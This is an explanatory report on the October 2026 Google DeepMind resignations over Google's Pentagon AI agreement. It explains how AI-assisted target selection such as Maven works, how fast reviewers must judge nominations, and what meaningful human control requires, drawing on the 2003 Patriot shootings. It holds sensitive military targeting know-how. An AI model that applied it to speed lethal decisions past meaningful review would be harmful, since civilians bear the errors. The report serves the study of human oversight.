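# The October 2026 Google DeepMind resignations: warnings about AI battlefield targeting and human oversight

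## Who resigned in October 2026 and what they warned about

In October 2026 two researchers, Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, resigned from Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, and publicly criticised the company's work for the US military. Much of the criticism concerned an agreement Google had signed in April 2026 with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025). One warning was that software can propose targets faster than people can check them. The other was that the agreement opens Google's AI to a much wider range of military uses than the company's staff had expected.

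Demis Hassabis cofounded DeepMind in London, where it still has its headquarters, and Google later acquired it. It develops Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. Hassabis called the laboratory "the AI engine room of Google" in a staff message published in August 2026 in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Google changed the laboratory's leadership that month. Its new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and employees saw the change as shifting power from London to California, according to Fortune (2026).

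DeepMind builds the models and Google's Cloud business sells them to governments and armed forces, so an engineer who has never worked on a military project can come to feel responsible for one. This arrangement was already causing friction in 2024, when nearly 200 DeepMind workers signed a letter, obtained by TIME, calling on Google to drop its contracts with military organisations.

The April 2026 agreement covers classified work on the Pentagon's closed government networks, where outsiders, including suppliers, may be unable to see how software is used. The news site The Information reported that the agreement permits the use of Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), that includes mission planning and weapons targeting. The BBC reported that the agreement also sets limits on domestic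 mass surveillance and autonomous weapons and calls for appropriate human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon named Google as one of eight companies with agreements on AI for classified networks, and described the intended work as support for lawful operations. These reports all concern permitted or intended uses, and none establishes that a military unit has picked a target with Gemini.

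### AI-assisted target selection and autonomous weapons

In AI-assisted target selection, software finds, ranks or describes possible targets, and a person decides whether to strike. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action.

Suppose a program scans drone footage and marks a truck as a probable missile launcher. If it sends the truck's position to an officer, that is a target nomination, a proposed target that the officer can approve or reject. Now suppose the program runs on board a drone, which detects the same truck and dives at it. The last human decision was to launch the drone, perhaps an hour earlier, and nobody decided whether to attack this truck.

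Google has done work of the first kind under Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which it supplied AI that analysed drone surveillance footage as part of the targeting process. Nolan (2026) recounted in Fortune that hundreds of employees signed a letter against the contract in 2018, several resigned, and Google chose not to renew it.

Both the agreement and Google's own principles refer to human oversight, a loose term for any arrangement in which people supervise an AI system, from an analyst who studies each image for an hour to an officer who clicks through a list of approvals. A meaningful check is a stricter standard, which requires that the reviewer have the time, information and authority to reject what the system proposes. An army can require a person to approve every strike, so that its system is by definition not an autonomous weapon, while giving that person no practical chance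 to refuse. The warning about speed describes this situation, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover.

### Sofia Liguori

Liguori is an Italian research engineer who lives in London. She trained in theoretical physics and worked on reinforcement learning, a method of teaching software by trial and reward, for video games. She joined DeepMind in May 2023. Her team there looked for socially useful applications of AI, and her project used it to route electricity through the power grid more efficiently. Breese reported that she now describes that work as "building the nice face of the devil".

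Liguori's activism began in August 2025, when she returned from maternity leave and wrote to her immediate colleagues about Google's contract with Israel. The following spring, she and more than 600 other employees petitioned Pichai to keep Google out of the Pentagon partnership. Google signed anyway. She stopped work in protest the next day, in April, using sick leave and holiday, and did not go back. Her last day as an employee was 20 October 2026, so she spent nearly six of her forty-one months at the company on leave in protest.

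In her resignation letter, which she sent to colleagues and posted online, Liguori urged them to "stay human". She wrote that she had stopped believing the company's technology would do society more good than harm. She could imagine a world in which AI helps to decarbonize power grids, cut waste and protect ecosystems, but she did not think that was the world in which companies were racing to build general-purpose AI. Biddle (2026) quoted the letter in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* and interviewed her by phone and text for The Intercept. She told him more bluntly that she could not bear to stay with an employer that would contribute to killing, or to developing a technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

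She worked on power grids, in a different department from anyone who handled the Pentagon's business, and none of her interviewers presents her as having seen the military systems in use. She saw first-hand how Google dealt with objections from its staff, but she speaks about targeting as an informed critic, and her claims about it need support from people who have studied it or done it.

### Andreas Kirsch

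Kirsch, an AI researcher, resigned earlier in October. He told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were neither meaningful nor sufficient for the safe and responsible deployment of AI in military and classified settings. This wording is EconoTimes' paraphrase of the BBC's report, so it is not a reliable guide to his exact words.

The substance of Kirsch's criticism is still clear enough, and it differs from Liguori's point about human review. Kirsch was criticising Google's oversight as a supplier, meaning how it decides what to sell and what it can find out afterwards. The officers who review target nominations answer to the Pentagon. Either kind of oversight can fail without the other. For example, Google could vet its customers carefully and still sell a tool whose users approve targets too quickly. Kirsch's criticism therefore supports the warning about the scope of the agreement,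 and only indirectly the one about speed.

On 21 October Kirsch congratulated Liguori on X for "having the courage to resign and speak out". In the same post, reproduced in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026), Kirsch said that so few others had done so partly because employment contracts forbade staff to criticise the company in public, which made them afraid to talk about AI safety and the use of AI in warfare. Liguori's ban was for life, and she broke it knowing that Google might sue. In early November, after more employees had found similar clauses in their contracts, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who had left. Google has also changed new employees' contracts, but researchers were still asking it to amend the old ones, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).

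This makes it hard to judge how widely others at the laboratory shared the two researchers' views. The BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but it didn't name them or give a number, and nobody has published a total. Two earlier departures are public. TelecomLive's *Google promised never to build AI weapons* reports that René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June over the Pentagon agreement. The DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, who left in July, described in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* how he fought the deal from inside the company. Four named people are too few to call an exodus, but the silence of other staff was poor evidence that they approved while a lifetime ban on criticism was in force.

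### The warning about speed

The warning about speed comes from Liguori, in an interview published by the Italian newspaper Il Fatto Quotidiano on 24 October, *Sofia Liguori, la fisica italiana che ha lasciato Google* (Tundo, 2026). The summary beneath the headline quotes her, in Italian, as arguing that the speed and the quantity of data reduce human review to a formality. The headline also quotes her as saying that AI in war causes a loss of control and dehumanises. Newspapers do tighten quotations for headlines and summaries, so the gist is safer to rely on than the exact wording.

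The argument is mainly about workload. Reviewers have limited time, and each nomination comes with material to read or watch. When software produces nominations faster, or attaches more data to each, reviewers must either delay the queue or look less closely. On this account, they keep the formal power to say no, but their review stops catching mistakes. Whether this happens in a given headquarters depends on how many reviewers it has and whether commanders let the queue wait, neither of which can be determined from Google's contract.

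Liguori's objection is distinct from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. More staff and a slower pace would largely address his objection, but automation bias could persist, because a reviewer with plenty of time may still defer to the machine.

Liguori has gone further elsewhere. In the podcast interview with Ette Media she argued, in the outlet's paraphrase, that the greatest danger may come from AI that works exactly as its makers intended, rather than from AI that fails, hallucinates or escapes human oversight. Her remark to Biddle about escalating the brutality of war is part of the same argument. If a system finds legitimate targets accurately and officers check each one carefully, the warning about speed no longer applies. But an army could still strike far more often than before, and Liguori would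 still object. A reader who doesn't oppose military AI as such can therefore accept the warning about speed but reject this broader objection.

### The warning about scope

On the second warning, Liguori told Ette Media that she saw an emerging pattern of companies giving the technology away with "no restriction, no safeguards". She stressed that they were at the same time "giving away any monitoring power".

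Taken literally, "no restriction" is too strong a description of the Pentagon agreement alone. If the BBC's account is right, the agreement limits domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, however strict or loose those limits are. But she was describing a pattern across several contracts, and the phrase is closer to the truth for the Israeli one, which Breese reports bars Google from denying its services to particular government bodies. It is unclear from the quotation whether "no safeguards" refers to contract terms or to safety filters, the settings and training that make a model refuse certain requests.

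Her remark about monitoring is the most specific of the three, and it is consistent with how classified networks generally work. A company that sells an ordinary cloud service can check usage records and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. If it cannot see how a customer uses the software, it depends on the customer to report any breach. Kirsch also complained about Google's oversight in classified settings, and this appears to be the only concern the two October resigners share.

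The idea that the agreement went beyond what staff expected is based on the views of a broader group of employees. More than 600 signed the petition to Pichai, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents who signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. They argued that the only way Google could be sure to avoid association with serious harms was "to reject any classified workloads". In May, while still an employee, Liguori told Bloomberg that the company had answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leadership. "But it's all left very broad," she said. That same month, DeepMind staff in Britain began a campaign to form what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory (Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

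Employees who petitioned against the agreement before Google signed it plainly expected it. Google's interest in classified work was also public. In May 2025, nearly a year before the agreement, Google Cloud announced that customers could run Gemini on systems authorised for secret and top secret work. But the agreement upset an older expectation. DeepMind had pledged never to work on military technology, as TIME noted in its report on the 2024 letter, and Liguori told Biddle that she had thought of DeepMind as a "dream company" that felt like a research institute. Employees who joined on that understanding could see classified work coming and still regard permission for any lawful purpose as a breach of it.

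### Objections that do not concern the Pentagon

In explaining why she left, Liguori gives at least as much weight to Israel as to the Pentagon. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract signed in 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israeli public bodies. Liguori told Breese that she knew "nothing" about the contract when she joined. She learned more while at home with her first child, during what she calls a live-streamed genocide in Gaza, and concluded that her employer was complicit. She also told Ette Media that people inside Google and an outside consultancy had warned the company beforehand that the contract could facilitate human rights violations, and had advised it not to supply AI tools.

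Google has said that its Israeli work is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military tasks relevant to weapons or intelligence. But Breese cites training materials leaked to The Intercept in 2022. According to these materials, Israeli state departments, including the defence ministry, had access to Google's full range of cloud AI tools, such as face detection and object tracking. The dispute is important, but it concerns a different customer and contract, so proof on either side would not establish what the Pentagon does with Gemini.

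A further objection, in Liguori's letter, concerned the economy and politics as a whole rather than war in particular. She called it "a terrible idea" to race to deploy agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, in present-day society, and she expected the result to be a net evil.

Liguori resigned over contracts that her employer had already signed. Her case does not depend on superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person, or on who should govern one. Biddle contrasts her with a number of researchers who left AI companies in 2026 because they feared that such a system might turn against humanity.

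### Google's reply

In response, Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. The principles call for human oversight, testing, safeguards, and conformity with international law and human rights. EconoTimes reports that when Google revised the principles in 2025, it cited global competition in AI and argued that companies and governments should work together on national security.

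If the reviews are thorough, this answers part of the criticism. It contradicts the suggestion that Google hands over its technology without conditions, and it places the Pentagon agreement within a policy the company had announced a year before signing. It does not address the concern about monitoring, because contracts are reviewed before or at signing, and Liguori and Kirsch were worried about what happens on classified networks afterwards.

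Liguori's experience is mixed evidence about the channels for staff to raise concerns. She could write to her team and post news articles about Nimbus internally. But she told Breese that a senior manager refused her request to discuss the contract at a team meeting, and that posts containing the word "genocide" were removed under a rule against aggressive language. The petition's failure to stop the agreement shows that the channels gave employees no power over the decision, but it doesn't alone show that they were a sham, since an employer can listen to its staff and still decide against them.

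Google's reply, as EconoTimes reports it, does not address the speed of target review. The closest it comes is the commitment to human oversight in the principles, but an officer who spends only a few seconds on each nominated target could still satisfy that wording.

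## How AI-assisted target selection works and how much time it leaves for review

The time an officer can spend on a proposed target depends on how fast nominations arrive and how much of the checking colleagues finished before the fighting began. The US armed forces publish an outline of their targeting procedure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. Commanders are to follow the publication unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. Headquarters may have newer procedures than this 2018 edition. It also describes what staff should do, which is weak evidence of what they did before any particular strike.

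The Joint Chiefs distinguish deliberate from dynamic targeting by how much warning staff have. Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners know about early enough to schedule, while dynamic targeting covers those that turn up too late for the current plan, which usually runs for 24 hours. Planners can schedule attacks on most mobile targets too, so the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns against equating deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles.

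### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon's main software for AI-assisted target selection is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, the drone-footage programme that Google left, and its main builder is Palantir, a US data-analysis company. The system puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models, programs trained to recognise objects in images, mark possible targets with a yellow box. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects one of these targets, compares the available means of attack by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike,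 and then watches the result in the same system.

Much of the time saved was previously spent on clerical work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that staff had spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Both men have reasons to praise the system, and Cukor's percentages sound more like an estimate than a measurement. But if they are roughly right, a headquarters could work much faster without shortening anyone's review. Commanders can use the saved hours to give analysts more time or to ask for more targets.

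Maven has spread well beyond the units that first tried it. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS puts the later figure at roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). The following month, the Marine Corps opened it to all of its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven also handles planning and intelligence sharing with allies, so the 80,000 users do not necessarily all select targets.

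### One target from detection to approval

A hypothetical case shows where software and people take part in target selection. A commander wants to stop an enemy's missile launches, and a satellite photographs several trucks at a warehouse on the edge of a town.

A computer-vision model marks the trucks in an image and labels two of them as missile carriers. An analyst looks at the image and accepts or rejects each label. The analyst may notice if the model has mistaken a fuel tanker for a carrier. But if the model has missed a carrier under netting, no box appears, so the analyst has nothing to review. Accuracy can also change with conditions. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it.

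In Maven's first trials in Somalia, its detections were wrong more than half the time. Kraus (2026) reports this in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, citing *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. During one raid, though, an algorithm spotted a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. Those early models are a poor guide to the current error rate. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm.

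Manson's book also quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A person can evidently confirm a label very quickly, but the label only means that an object looks like a missile carrier. Under the doctrine, several more checks should follow before anyone attacks the object.

Next, the software places other data about the warehouse beside the image, perhaps an intercepted call, a radar track and an informant's report from last year. An analyst has to decide whether they all concern the same building and period. Old records and wrong coordinates cause mistakes. So does false confirmation, when two reports that seem independent come from the same informant.

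Identification is harder than detection because it requires working out what the warehouse is for. The Air Force concedes that people usually cannot observe a target's function directly and that working it out can take speculation and a good deal of reasoning. A vision model can recognise a truck, and software can show that similar trucks came on six nights out of ten. An analyst has to judge whether this pattern indicates missiles or food, and can be wrong even if every detection is correct.

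If the analyst believes the warehouse is a missile store, staff open an electronic folder on it and enter it as a nomination. They then add intelligence, choose the exact points a weapon should hit, and record why destroying the building would serve the commander's aims. Software can fill in much of the folder. Doubts can get lost as the entry is passed on. If the first analyst writes "probable" and a colleague cuts the word to shorten the entry, the next reader may mistake a guess for a finding. The doctrine also uses "nomination" for a later stage, when a commander takes a target that has passed its checks and proposes attacking it in a given period.

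Outside intelligence agencies can then examine the folder in an optional step called vetting. The Joint Chiefs advise against requiring it for every target, because that would strain the agencies and divert effort from risky targets, such as buildings with both civilian and military uses. A commander may also go ahead despite the agencies' doubts. The armed forces were therefore already limiting expert review in 2018, before language models were part of the process.

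In the next step, validation, a board or similar body confirms that the target fits the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the military's own orders on when it may use force. Staff also consult the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. Software can compare the warehouse's coordinates with the list almost instantly, but it cannot detect that a clinic moved into the building last month if nobody has added the clinic to the list. The Joint Chiefs call for continuous updates, and their older instruction, *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015), has a separate procedure for places whose status changes. This check depends on whoever maintains the list, and a reviewer with an extra half hour may still have no way to find a missing entry.

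Specialists then choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Models of the weapon's effects account for the size, shape and hardness of the target and the angle at which the weapon falls, but a person has to judge who is likely to be inside or nearby at the planned hour. If analysts assume a warehouse will be empty at night and families are sheltering there, the estimate will be wrong however precise the calculation. Analysts qualify for this work in a five-day course of about 40 hours, 12 of them practical exercises, according to the syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026). Under the doctrine, commanders may not base their decision on the casualty estimate alone. When the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, they must refer the target to the defence secretary or the president.

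A military lawyer advises on whether the attack would be lawful, including whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. Software can retrieve the applicable rules and restrictions. The lawyer normally relies on the same target folder as everyone else, so sound legal advice can be based on a misidentified target.

Finally, the commander approves a prioritised list of targets or delegates that approval. Software can sort and display the list, which may contain more targets than the available forces can attack. The commander has to weigh each target's value against the risks, often from only a summary of the target's folder. Before the attack, staff and crews should confirm that the target is where the folder places it and that striking it still serves the plan.

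A careful reader at any of these stages could stop the strike on the warehouse. But the checks are not fully independent, because the harm estimate, the legal advice and the approval all start from the analysts' claim that the building holds missiles. If the analysts are wrong, later reviewers will catch the mistake only if they have time to go back to the evidence.

### Targets that will not wait

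If one of the trucks drives away with a missile on board, staff switch to the dynamic procedure of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing a target means confirming its identity and exact position. The "target" step then combines most of the work done on the warehouse: validating the target, checking legal restrictions and the no-strike list, choosing a weapon, estimating civilian harm and deciding whether to strike. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that this step can take a long time because it has so many requirements, and they allow staff to work on several at once.

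If the aircraft that finds the truck can also attack it, they accept "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". To compensate, they want commanders to decide as much as possible in advance, including which kinds of target justify acting quickly and how much risk to civilians is acceptable. Agreeing on rules beforehand can avoid much of the argument, but someone still has to confirm that the truck is the one carrying the missile.

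AI is speeding up the find and fix steps in particular, according to Manson in GZERO Media (2026). If staff locate a single truck five minutes sooner, they have five more minutes to review the target before it disappears. But faster searching also turns up more trucks, and Manson thinks the pace is eroding people's ability to verify and cross-check.

### Where a language model could enter

Computer vision deals with images. A language model such as Gemini works mainly with text, and much of a target folder is text.

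The best-documented case is Claude, a model from the US company Anthropic. CSIS reports that Claude has supplied Maven's language functions through a layer of Palantir software. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that US forces were using both computer vision and Claude in the war with Iran. Unpublished Palantir documents reviewed by CSIS describe tools for analysing uploaded files, building assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and creating functions that run on a language model. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, told Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and find patterns across thousands of detections.

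Other evidence is weaker. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield, receives proposed courses of action and advances parts of the plan from the same window. The demonstration showed features that were then only planned. Maven also has an algorithm that ranks options for a strike, but CSIS says it ranks the aircraft or weapons for a chosen target and does not attribute it to a language model. None of these sources documents a language model writing the nomination for an identified target or deciding which targets came first.

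Even less is known about Gemini. Google has an agreement for classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of the newly contracted companies' models, if any, would become available in Maven. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that after depending on one supplier, the department would never again be "single-threaded" with any one model. That makes Gemini's use in Maven plausible. But when he compared the companies' strengths in March 2026, he said Google's video holdings gave Gemini advantages in robotics and did not mention targeting.

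The uses of Gemini described here for the warehouse case are therefore inferred from what such models do elsewhere. Gemini could summarise forty intelligence reports in a paragraph. The main danger is that the summary would leave out the one report that mentions a bakery, because a reviewer who read only the summary would have no reason to look for it. Gemini could also draft the nomination, but it might add a detail that appears in no source or describe weak evidence as confidently as strong evidence. Finally, it could rank nominations by military value alone. If the warehouse came third out of 400, busy staff would look at it early and might take its high rank as a sign that the evidence was good.

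Linking each sentence to the original report would make all of this easier to check, but reviewers would still need time to open the links and would still be prone to automation bias.

### What the published speed figures measure

The most cited staffing figure comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment formation that developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco, who interviewed members of the corps and contractors in 2023 and 2024 and attended one exercise, reported that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people had matched the performance of a celebrated US cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war that began in 2003.

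This is good evidence that the software saves labour. Probasco attributes the gain to automatic highlighting of images and to a digital workflow that carries a request from analysts to decision-makers to firing units, so not all of it comes from AI. But the corps was firing at practice targets, and there were no civilians it could misidentify. Probasco left out operational details because the system was in use, and the paper gives no target count or error rate for the comparison. The comparison therefore cannot show that 20 people examined each target as carefully as 2,000 had.

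Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. That would be one every 3.6 seconds. Even if all 20 members of the cell did nothing but make decisions, each person would have only 72 seconds per decision. Probasco does not report that anyone achieved this rate.

Another widely repeated claim, that Maven went from under 100 targets a day to 1,000, and then to 5,000 with language models, traces back to Manson. GZERO Media gives her figures as about 1,000 a day before language models and 5,000 after. According to CSIS, an unnamed NGA official in her book credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Those ratios imply a starting point of about 100 a day. CSIS cites no test or log to support these increases, and to "process" a target could mean anything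 from detecting it to completing every check. The 5,000 figure is best read as one insider's estimate of capacity.

Counts from actual operations are much lower. When the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass possible targets to Ukraine in 2022, it shared 70 on some days and 267 on its record day, according to Kraus. In the 2026 air war against Iran, Stanley said, US forces used the system in striking "13,000 targets in 38 days". That averages 342 a day, although the first day exceeded 1,000. Breaking Defense (2026), which reported Stanley's remarks, also wrote of 13,000 airstrikes, which is a different measure because one target can take several strikes.

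The same report disclosed that Pentagon users used 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). This shows heavy use, but not how much of it was for targeting, because supply requests and target summaries both use tokens. Manson told Hendrix that Central Command has said AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. She added that the first day's total did not have to be the result of AI.

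### How much time a reviewer gets

The following calculations are illustrative and don't describe a real headquarters. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but reviewers work in parallel, so each target can get more than 86 seconds of attention. If each nomination needs 30 minutes of one person's time, a thousand need 500 hours of work, so about 21 reviewers must be on duty at all times. With eight-hour shifts, that takes 63 people, which is manageable for a large headquarters.

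The table applies the same arithmetic to Liguori's point about workload. It assumes that nominations arrive evenly around the clock and that reviewers never take a break. The first row uses the average number of targets struck per day in Iran as a stand-in for the number of nominations.

| Nominations a day | Average gap between them | Reviewers on duty to give each 30 minutes | Time for each with 20 on duty |
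|---|---|---|---|
| 342 | about 4 minutes | 8 | 84 minutes |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 21 | 29 minutes |
| 5,000 | 17 seconds | 105 | under 6 minutes |

Real conditions could easily require more reviewers. If an analyst, a specialist in civilian harm and a lawyer each need 30 minutes, a thousand nominations require 63 people on duty instead of 21. If all thousand arrive within six hours, even a single half-hour review of each takes 84 people.

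They could be better too, so the average rate proves little by itself. US regional commands keep databases of targets for their war plans, often with folders prepared in peacetime. If aircraft strike an air base in the first hour of a war, staff may already have spent weeks on it and need only confirm that nothing has changed. Suppose 900 of the thousand targets are prepared ones that need five minutes each, while 100 are new and need 30. The total review time falls from 500 hours to 125, which six reviewers on duty can handle. Judging whether reviewers had enough time on a given day therefore requires the share of prepared targets and the age of their folders, as well as the total number of targets. An old folder can be thorough but out of date, and the Joint Chiefs want the intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns when considerable time has passed since validation.

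For the hundred new targets, the average overstates the time available for review. If a missile truck will reach a tunnel in eight minutes, adding reviewers can't make a half-hour review possible. One reviewer can check the no-strike list while another studies the video, but some tasks have to wait for others. A lawyer can't assess the likely civilian harm until someone has estimated it. A headquarters could therefore have enough review time on average and still rush the decisions in which a mistake is most likely.

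Time matters because it lets reviewers catch errors. The number of wrong targets that get through is the number of nominations, multiplied by the share that are wrong, multiplied by the share of those that reviewers miss. If 5 per cent of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers catch 60 per cent of those 50 errors, 20 get through. With 5,000 nominations and the same rates, 100 get through. If the reviewers are so hurried that they catch only 30 per cent, 175 get through, which is nearly nine times as many as in the first case, though there are only five times as many nominations.

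The same formula can also give a result that favours the software. If better models cut the share of wrong nominations from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, a thousand nominations would contain 20 errors before review, the same number the slower process let through after review.

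## What makes a human check meaningful, and how people review machine advice

The share of wrong nominations that reviewers catch depends on how much time they have, what they can see, what they know about the software and what happens to them if they object. Suppose the warehouse on the edge of town stores food. To reject it, an officer needs enough time to open the target folder and some evidence that has not passed through the same software, such as the raw video or a report from someone who knows the building. If the software's summary wrongly lists the building as a missile store, rereading the summary will not reveal the mistake. The officer also needs to know how the software tends to fail, because an overall accuracy figure such as 95 per cent does not show where to look for errors. A reviewer who knows that the software confuses fuel tankers with missile carriers, for example, will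 look hard at the tankers.

Reviewers need authority too. An analyst who can only attach a comment to a nomination has less power than a board that can remove the target. Even a board will rarely use that power if its members face penalties or extra work for rejecting targets. If a commander counts approvals per shift, or demands a written explanation for every rejection and none for an approval, officers will learn to approve. Reviewers must also be allowed to delay a decision, because an officer with doubts often knows only that the evidence is thin, not that the target is wrong.

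### "Meaningful human control" and the Red Cross position

The idea of a meaningful check comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits the British campaign group Article 36 with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". Government delegates met in Geneva in November 2013 to discuss these weapons, and Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked them what would count as meaningful human control over individual attacks. Article 36 takes the term to mean that people make a legal decision and reason morally about each attack.

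Roff and Moyes's *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a later briefing for the same forum, starts from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise substantive control. For Roff and Moyes, control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the technology and the setting; a chance to act and intervene in time; and someone who is accountable. They treat "meaningful" as a placeholder for a standard that governments still have to negotiate. This openness made the phrase easy for states and campaigners to adopt, but makes it hard to tell whether a given headquarters complies.

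The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, applies a similar standard to AI-assisted target selection. In its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the ICRC argues that the law requires people to judge whether an attack is lawful, using all the information reasonably available. It calls a person "a human rubber stamp" if they launch an attack based solely on the software's output.

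An officer who reads a two-line summary of the warehouse and clicks "approve" would therefore meet neither standard, because the officer would not have deliberated as Article 36 asks or made the independent legal judgement the ICRC asks for. The ICRC's wording is probably easier to meet in a hurry, since less information is reasonably available to a commander under fire.

The ICRC does not oppose the software and thinks careful use could reduce harm to civilians, for example by alerting forces that civilians are present. It asks developers to build interfaces that don't overwhelm users and that let them challenge an output. It wants to ban some autonomous weapons, but not all. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that it seeks bans on weapons whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict and on weapons that target people directly.

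### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which defend against missiles and aircraft, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three crew members. Patriot's software was much older than the models now in Maven, but its crews also had to judge a machine's label under pressure.

On 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly but got no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the transponder without the pilots' knowledge. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

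The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were far too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery also had little independent evidence, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and the crew could not see the wider air picture. If the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so a forced delay would probably have saved the aircraft. But the crew believed that a missile was coming straight at them, and if they had been right, waiting could have killed them. Crews would face that risk even if an army promised not to punish them for hesitating.

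The crew also did not understand the system's errors. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who led a study of the shootings, reported that earlier tests had shown the software misclassifying aircraft. Hawley (2007) wrote in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that these findings never reached operator training. He attributed the operators' automation bias to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Hawley had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in 1992, so he had some stake in this explanation. But the British inquiry also found that crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, agreed that crews trusted it.

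After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone switched them to ready. Then radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. In automatic mode, that order made the system fire, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, thinks the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what would follow. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, which Hawley considered unfair hindsight. The second look failed because the officer responsible for it did not realize the order would launch a missile.

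The Air Force then took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This added a reviewer outside the battery, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Hawley thought the decision took Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

The Army also changed its training, adding incidents like those of 2003 and teaching operators to question the software's classifications. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script, and that courses had not become much longer. For about 20 years, a mandate under Title 10, the part of US federal law that governs the armed forces, had required "positive human control" over such systems. Hawley compares it to the Pentagon's later policy on autonomous weapons,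 Directive 3000.09. In his experience, developers and commanders could claim to meet the requirement with little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

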